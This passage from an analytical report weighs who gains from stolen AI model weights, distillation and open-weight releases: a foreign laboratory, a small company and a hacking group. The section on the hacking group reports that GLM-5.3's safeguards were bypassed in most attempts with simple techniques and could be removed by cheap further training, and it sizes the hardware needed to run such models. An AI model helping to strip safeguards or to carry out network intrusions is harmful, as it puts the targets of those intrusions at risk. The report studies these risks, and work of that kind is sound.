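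An announcement alone can help rivals by showing them that an ability is possible and worth pursuing. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Training methods can also leak even if the weights stay secret. Toner notes that in 2023 an intruder took information about OpenAI's methods from the company's internal communications.

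Leading companies also use internal-only models to generate training data for their products, according to Interconnects. An outsider who copies such a product is therefore learning from a model trained on the output of a stronger one. Stealing the internal model would give the outsider direct access to the stronger model. Lambert expected in February that no leading company would soon stop selling access through an API, and the return of Fable 5 supports that prediction. But companies can keep selling good models while reserving their best for internal use, which would make the secrecy of the best models' weights matter more.

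### A well-funded foreign laboratory

A foreign laboratory with its own base model, thousands of chips and experienced researchers doesn't need another lab's open base model, though studying one may save it some work. A rival's outputs can help it start on new skills, but it still has to do its own reinforcement learning. Judging by GLM-5.3, that training can bring large gains within a couple of months.

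Stolen weights would give a laboratory a finished model without the delay of training one. Epoch points out that even a company that immediately understood a rival's methods might need three months for a new training run, during which the rival would keep improving.

This outsider is also the best equipped to use the weights. It has the chips to run a very large model, engineers who could work out an unfamiliar architecture, and possibly the help of a state intelligence service. It could use the stolen model as a teacher, or as a research assistant that the provider can't monitor. Weights matter most for this actor, particularly those of an unreleased model.

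Stolen training data could also help a developer catch up without the weights. Toner describes an April 2026 breach in which hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies data to leading American developers. A developer that protects its own weights can still lose part of its advantage through a supplier.

### A small company

A small company usually wants a model that does a particular job at a reasonable price. Stolen weights would be of little use to it, because it has customers, investors and a legal address, and a court could shut down a product built on them. A good open model, whether finished or base, matters most to the company because it can start from someone else's pretraining and spend its own budget on a few skills.

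Outputs from a closed model are a useful addition, especially for a narrow task, but the provider's terms may forbid training a competing model on them. With an open-weight teacher, like the one the SERA project used, the company can often avoid that restriction and also get token probabilities.

Many American businesses already depend on open models from China. The House Homeland Security Committee examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, use them. It found that companies adopted the models for their low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance, and that the United States had no open-weight alternative as good at the same price. One risk of this dependence is that a model may not stay free as a company grows. The committee notes that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

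The small company would hardly be affected if every closed provider protected its weights perfectly, but it would be hurt much more if developers stopped releasing open models.

### A malicious group with one server

For a group that wants to break into computer networks, a model's size matters as well as its ability. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of fast memory. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*, so it takes up 744 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. It fits on one such server, with room left for the text it is processing. GLM-5.3 should fit too, since it has the same base model.

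Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would need 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each, and still 1,400 if compressed to half a byte. If the group stole a closed model of similar size, it couldn't run it normally on this server. It could rent more hardware, but that would cost more and might attract attention. Z.ai has also released a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 160 gigabytes, slightly more than one of the server's eight chips can hold.

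An open-weight model that already has the necessary skills therefore matters most, because the group may need to train it only a little or not at all. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. If these failed, the group could remove the safeguards by further training, which the House Homeland Security Committee estimates would cost a few thousand dollars in compute. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June, users of Russian-language hacking forums were already discussing how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's restrictions.

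Distillation would be harder for this group than downloading a model, because the group would have to collect and filter answers, and closed providers block many of the answers it wants most. The group benefits from distillation mainly when a large developer uses it to improve an open-weight model and then releases the result.

The group's attacks may still fail. Kimi K3 completed the institutes' full simulated attack in only one of ten attempts, and the simulated network had no active defenders or security alerts to avoid. According to Z.ai's results, GLM-5.3 is better at building attacks, but defenders can run it too. However, the group can retry cheaply, choose poorly defended targets and have a person help when the model gets stuck.

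Keeping a closed model's weights secret delays this group until an open model can do the same job. A public leak would shorten the delay even if the leaked model were too large for the group's server, because someone with more hardware could distil it into a smaller model and release that.
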